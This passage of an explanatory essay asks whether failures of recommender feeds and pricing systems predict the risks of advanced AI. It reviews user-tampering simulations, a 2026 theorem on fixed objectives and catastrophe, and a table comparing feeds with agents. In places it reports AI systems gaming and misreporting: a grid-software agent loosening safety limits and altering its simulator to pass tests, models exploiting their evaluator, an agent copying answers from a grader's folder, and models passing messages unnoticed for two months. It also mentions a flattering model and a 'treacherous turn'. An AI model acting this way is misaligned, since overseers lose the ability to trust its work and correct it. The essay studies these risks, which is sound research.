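Vendrov replied that a small but growing share of recommenders use reinforcement learning, and that these can carry out complex new sequences of actions in a changing world. Shah asked how Vendrov knew this. Shah thought most systems trained this way only repeat what has worked before, though some of the largest game-playing systems, such as AlphaZero, may be exceptions.

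In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their essay conceding that the evidence of harm was "quite weak and speculative", but they maintained that their main argument did not depend on it.

Vendrov and Shah still disagreed about remedies. Vendrov wanted recommenders to optimize for what users would endorse on reflection. Shah imagined a company that trains a reward model on thousands of such judgements, but the model gives high scores to terrible content unlike anything in its training data. That would be an extremal failure, so the new proxy could fail in the same way as the old one.

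Randomized experiments since 2021 have shown that a feed can change how people feel and what they believe, which weakens Shah's objection that there was little evidence of harm. Shah's description of recommenders still fits most feeds, which score each post by the immediate reactions it is likely to get, but it doesn't fit AI agents, which work through long tasks they have never seen before. By Shah's criterion, the failures of agents are now a better guide to advanced AI than the failures of feeds.

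### Whether feeds change what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses feeds to illustrate the stronger claim that a system with the wrong objective may change people to achieve it. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that algorithms that maximize clicks over the long term will learn to make people more predictable, and that this may be contributing to polarization and extremism. In a statement to a US Senate forum on AI, he listed this kind of manipulation among the risks of existing systems.

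Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a learning program would discover such a strategy. Their program recommended 30 political articles to a simulated user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Each article from the opposing side raised the user's chance of clicking on later articles from their own side, up to 75%.

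The program used Q-learning, like the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues. With left-wing users, it first recommended left-wing and centrist articles to find out what they liked. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but polarized the users. Finally, it returned to left-wing articles. It learned to exploit polarization with every type of user except centrists.

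A simplified version shows why this takes planning. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to raise the left-wing user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article from 40% to 75%. Thirty left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks, while eight right-wing articles followed by 22 left-wing ones would get 17.3. Starting with the right-wing articles gets more clicks only if the program has at least 15 articles left to recommend in total, and a program that optimized only for the next click would never do it.

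Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. Their definition suggests that a recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations could not affect users' later preferences. The researchers built the polarizing effect into their simulation, basing it loosely on studies of social media users. The experiment therefore shows that a program able to plan will find this opportunity if it exists, but not that it exists on real platforms.

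Russell also co-authored a more detailed simulation study, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). It compared a recommender that pursued immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning to pursue engagement over time. The items that simulated users chose were valued by three sets of preferences: the users' current ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The last column of the table shows results for a long-term recommender that was also rewarded for the second and third measures.

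| Value of chosen items, judged by | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term engagement, all three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (the proxy) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Pursuing long-term engagement raised the proxy by 31%, but the items users chose had no value by their original standards. The recommender that pursued immediate engagement shifted preferences in the same direction, though by less, so planning worsened the problem in this simulation but was not necessary for it. Rewarding all three measures mostly prevented the shift but reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the long-term recommender.

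A real company cannot observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. When they used this model to train and assess a recommender optimized only for engagement, it estimated the sum of the three measures at 7.17, while the true figure was 3.36. For a recommender trained on all three measures, the estimate was close to the truth. The model therefore ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly overestimated the score of the harmful one, which a company would most need to detect.

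Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that they set up their simulation so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

The experiment on X comes closest to such a measurement. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching to the algorithmic feed made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. According to the University of St. Gallen, these users also expressed more pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine.

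A real feed can therefore change opinions within seven weeks. But Russell's explanation also requires the algorithm to favour certain posts because of their effect on users' later clicks. If conservative posts got more engagement straight away, the algorithm would have promoted them even if nobody's opinions could change. The experiment cannot distinguish this from user tampering. It also found no effect on polarization, the harm Russell suspected. A platform could test Russell's explanation by randomly assigning users to a recommender trained for immediate engagement or one trained for engagement over months, then checking whose clicks become easier to predict.

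### A theorem about fixed objectives

None of this shows how bad the outcome could be if the optimizer were far more capable. Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy studied that question mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026). They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. In their model, a designer writes a fixed proxy for what people want, and an agent that knows exactly how its actions affect the world chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

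In the model, a robot with an untrained neural network has no information about the world or its designer's wishes, so it probably falls over and lies there, leaving the world about as good as before. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal has a great deal of information about the world but none about those wishes. It rearranges the world to suit its goal, and in the model nearly all such arrangements are close to worthless. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the values in these two cases.

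*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) revised these reference points in November. The upper one is now the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent, and the lower one is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The severity of a failure depends on how far the world's value falls from the upper point towards the lower one. A robot that knocks over a vase lowers it very slightly, while a catastrophic agent undoes much of what human activity has achieved. The failures of deployed systems described so far are all close to the upper point, so they provide no data on the range the theorem is about.

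The theorem in the March paper gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a proxy must contain about the designer's true preferences if the agent is to avoid catastrophe on average:

information ≥ D / p

D = V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))

Here p is the highest chance a capable agent could have of bringing about any one outcome. V is the threshold for catastrophe, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. Lowercase v is the average value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half the standard deviation of that value.

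A special case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the possible outcomes fall into 1,000 groups and only one group will be achievable, but the designer does not know which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group, so the designer needs the top-scoring outcome to be good in most of the groups. Ensuring this takes about D bits per group, or about 1,000 times D bits in total, because knowing which outcomes are good in one group does not help identify the good outcomes in another.

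If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If the chance of bringing about any particular outcome is at most one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need nearly 8,000 times as many comparisons as there are in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset.

The March paper gives the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the software still passes, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but the paper argues there are too many such possibilities to list.

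#### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Real preferences are more regular, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues therefore extended the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, where p is the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in the group. They argue that p would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

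The conclusion depends heavily on this point. If a group contains a billion outcomes, and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, at least one will be possible 63% of the time, and the minimum in the example falls from 2.3 billion bits to 3.7 bits. The real figure could lie anywhere between these extremes, and nobody has measured how outcomes group together in this sense.

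The theorem also assumes that possible outcomes are no more likely to be good than impossible ones. Laws, locks and safety equipment exist to put bad outcomes out of reach, so possible outcomes are probably better than the theorem assumes, at least until an agent can get around these barriers.

Another assumption explains why the theorem predicts catastrophe when similar mathematics does not. Marklund and colleagues assume that the world is already far better than the average outcome an agent could produce, so an uninformed choice does great damage. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, an uninformed choice loses nothing, because the starting policy is only as good as an average response. Marklund and colleagues' assumption is plausible for the world as a whole, which people have spent centuries arranging to suit themselves. It is less plausible for one answer from a chatbot, so laboratory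 curves for chatbot answers may reveal little about how much is lost when an agent can change the world. Aouad and colleagues also expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. Some proxy, optimized to a limited degree, will leave the world better than an uninformed policy would, however little information the designer can supply. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies might turn out better than others. Together, the two theorems imply a pattern like the one in best-of-n experiments, where weak optimization improves outcomes and stronger optimization eventually worsens them, ending in catastrophe if the proxy contains too little information. The theorems do not locate the point where outcomes start to worsen, so a developer could not use them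 to decide how much optimization is safe.

The theorems also leave out two important kinds of system. One is an agent whose designer keeps correcting the objective as it works, which the March paper presents as a promising remedy. The other is a model that a company trains for a limited time and then deploys without further training, as most AI companies do. Such a model does not explicitly maximize anything once deployed, but it might still behave as if it did, a question the paper leaves to future research.

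### Models that understand the request

The older curves also might not apply to advanced AI because, in the simulations and reward-model experiments, the score was the optimizer's only information about what people wanted. A language model learns a lot from text about what people want before anyone trains it on a score, so it may recognize that a loophole is not what the user intended.

Researchers have been moving away from fixed, handwritten objectives. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan recalls that researchers used to pretend they could write down a perfect reward function, then turned to learning one from human feedback. Shah argues that optimizing a fixed reward seems dangerous mainly because we expect to get the reward wrong. A system uncertain about people's preferences would have good reason to spend a long time learning about them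 first. Shah also doubts that a small error in how such a system learned would make it willing to murder people, since there is so much evidence that people do not want to be murdered.

Shah does not regard this as a solution, because nobody knows how to specify such a system correctly, and small mistakes might still be disastrous. But the argument makes the theorem matter less in practice. A terabyte of text holds 8 trillion bits, more than 3,000 times the 2.3 billion in the example. Only part of that text concerns what people value, but a model trained on it could easily learn more about human preferences than it could from any set of ratings.

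The theorem, however, concerns the information in the objective, and a model can have information that its objective leaves out. A coding agent may have learned that the user wants a working program, even though its training rewards it for passing the tests. This protects the user only if training leads the agent to act on what it has learned.

Results from 2026 are mixed. Stronger coding models had smaller gaps in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but the models in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* began to exploit their evaluator only once they could predict its verdicts. Greater understanding can therefore help a model do what people want, but also fool them.

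The two views lead to different predictions about training larger and larger models on the same flawed reward. If the models' understanding protects people, the gap should shrink as the models grow. If the models mainly use that understanding to raise their scores, the gap should widen once they can predict the grader's mistakes.

### Where present cases understate or overstate the danger

Existing systems differ from advanced AI in several ways. If someone judged the danger of advanced AI from the failures of existing systems alone, some of these differences would likely lead them to overestimate it and others to underestimate it. The last column of the table gives the likely error for each difference.

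| | Feeds, auctions and pricing programs | AI agents today | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Rare | Long tasks with many steps | Understates |
| Range of actions | Ordering posts, choosing ads, setting prices | Whatever text and code can do | Understates |
| Influence over measurement and correction | Mostly indirect, through users | Direct in some tests | Understates |
| Time to notice and reverse harm | Days to more than a year | Days to months | Probably understates |
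| Understanding of the intended goal | None | Considerable | Overstates, if training makes use of it |
| Exploitation by other people | Common | Less central | Overstates what the system does alone |

A system that looks only one step ahead will find only the exploits that raise its score immediately. The strategy used by Kasirzadeh and Evans's program required a period of fewer clicks before it succeeded, and an ordinary feed would not follow such a strategy. A record made up mostly of short-sighted systems will therefore contain few failures that depend on planning ahead. It would also miss what Vendrov and Nixon call a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is capable enough to stop. Feeds and auctions have no plans to conceal, so their record can't show how likely such a turn is.

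**Range of actions.** A feed might choose one post from 1,000 candidates, while a model that writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts. Most of those texts are nonsense, but the number gives a rough idea of how little of the range a test can cover. The wider range also includes safe actions unavailable to a feed, such as asking what the user meant or reporting that a task is impossible. The danger therefore does not grow in proportion to the number of options, but it is still greater than the evidence from feeds and pricing programs suggests.

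**Influence over measurement.** A feed can influence what people click, but it cannot add false clicks to the log. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which a system alters how its own reward is calculated. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering would not stop user tampering, because they require that users' hidden preferences have no influence on what the system observes, and a recommender needs that influence to learn what people like.

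Another remedy would reward the recommender according to a model of the user's original preferences instead of the user's clicks. This removes the incentive to change the user's preferences, but it also penalizes the recommender for adapting when people's interests change on their own, so someone who became interested in politics would rarely see political content.

AI agents can sometimes get access to the measurement itself, as when one copied the answers from a grader's folder. The score then no longer measures the quality of the work, however good the original tests were. Evidence from feeds doesn't show how often more capable agents would do this, and the evidence from agents themselves comes mostly from testing.

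Even a system that does not plan can undermine an attempt to correct it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from users' responses to the campaign as it would from any other data, with no aim of resisting it, and adjusted what it showed them. After the campaign ended, the platform remained more engaging than before. An agent that could foresee a correction might also act to prevent it, but evidence from recommender feeds cannot measure this.

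**Noticing and reversing harm.** Companies can correct recommenders once they see a problem. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes cases in which companies changed real recommenders to serve human values. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah expects something similar with more advanced systems. He thinks that if an AI deliberately hid information, people would wonder why it had not come up and would investigate. Noticing a problem can take a while, though. OpenAI needed over two months to discover that its models were passing messages.

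Delay does more harm when a system works faster. OpenAI took five days to release and withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. In that time, an agent that worked 100 times as fast as a person could do 500 days of a person's work. Switching a system off also may not undo its effects, as the experiment on X showed. But people might detect some failures of advanced AI sooner than they detect the effects of a feed, because a power cut is easier to notice than a gradual change in political attitudes.

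A recommendation feed has no representation of what its users hope to get from it, so its failures are a poor guide to how a system that understands its users' goals would behave. This is the strongest reason to think that the older cases overstate the danger from advanced AI, but it holds only if training rewards a model for acting on that understanding.

Video makers, publishers and scam advertisers caused many of the failures of feeds and auctions by adapting to the rules. These systems would have done less harm without them, so the cases overstate the harm an optimizer does by itself. The harm could be greater than in these cases once the exploiters have advanced AI of their own. Vendrov and Nixon see the constant attacks on recommenders as the best available test of whether a system stays reliable under pressure, but today's attackers are mostly people.

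These exploiters may also be the closest existing counterpart to advanced AI. They plan ahead, have many actions to choose from and usually understand the purpose of the rules they are exploiting. Scam advertisers knew what Meta's policies were for and still worked against that purpose, and the knowledge probably helped them find wording that would pass. Meta cannot change what its advertisers want, but an AI developer can try to shape what a model aims for. How well the scammers' behaviour predicts that of advanced AI therefore depends on how reliably training can shape a model's aims.
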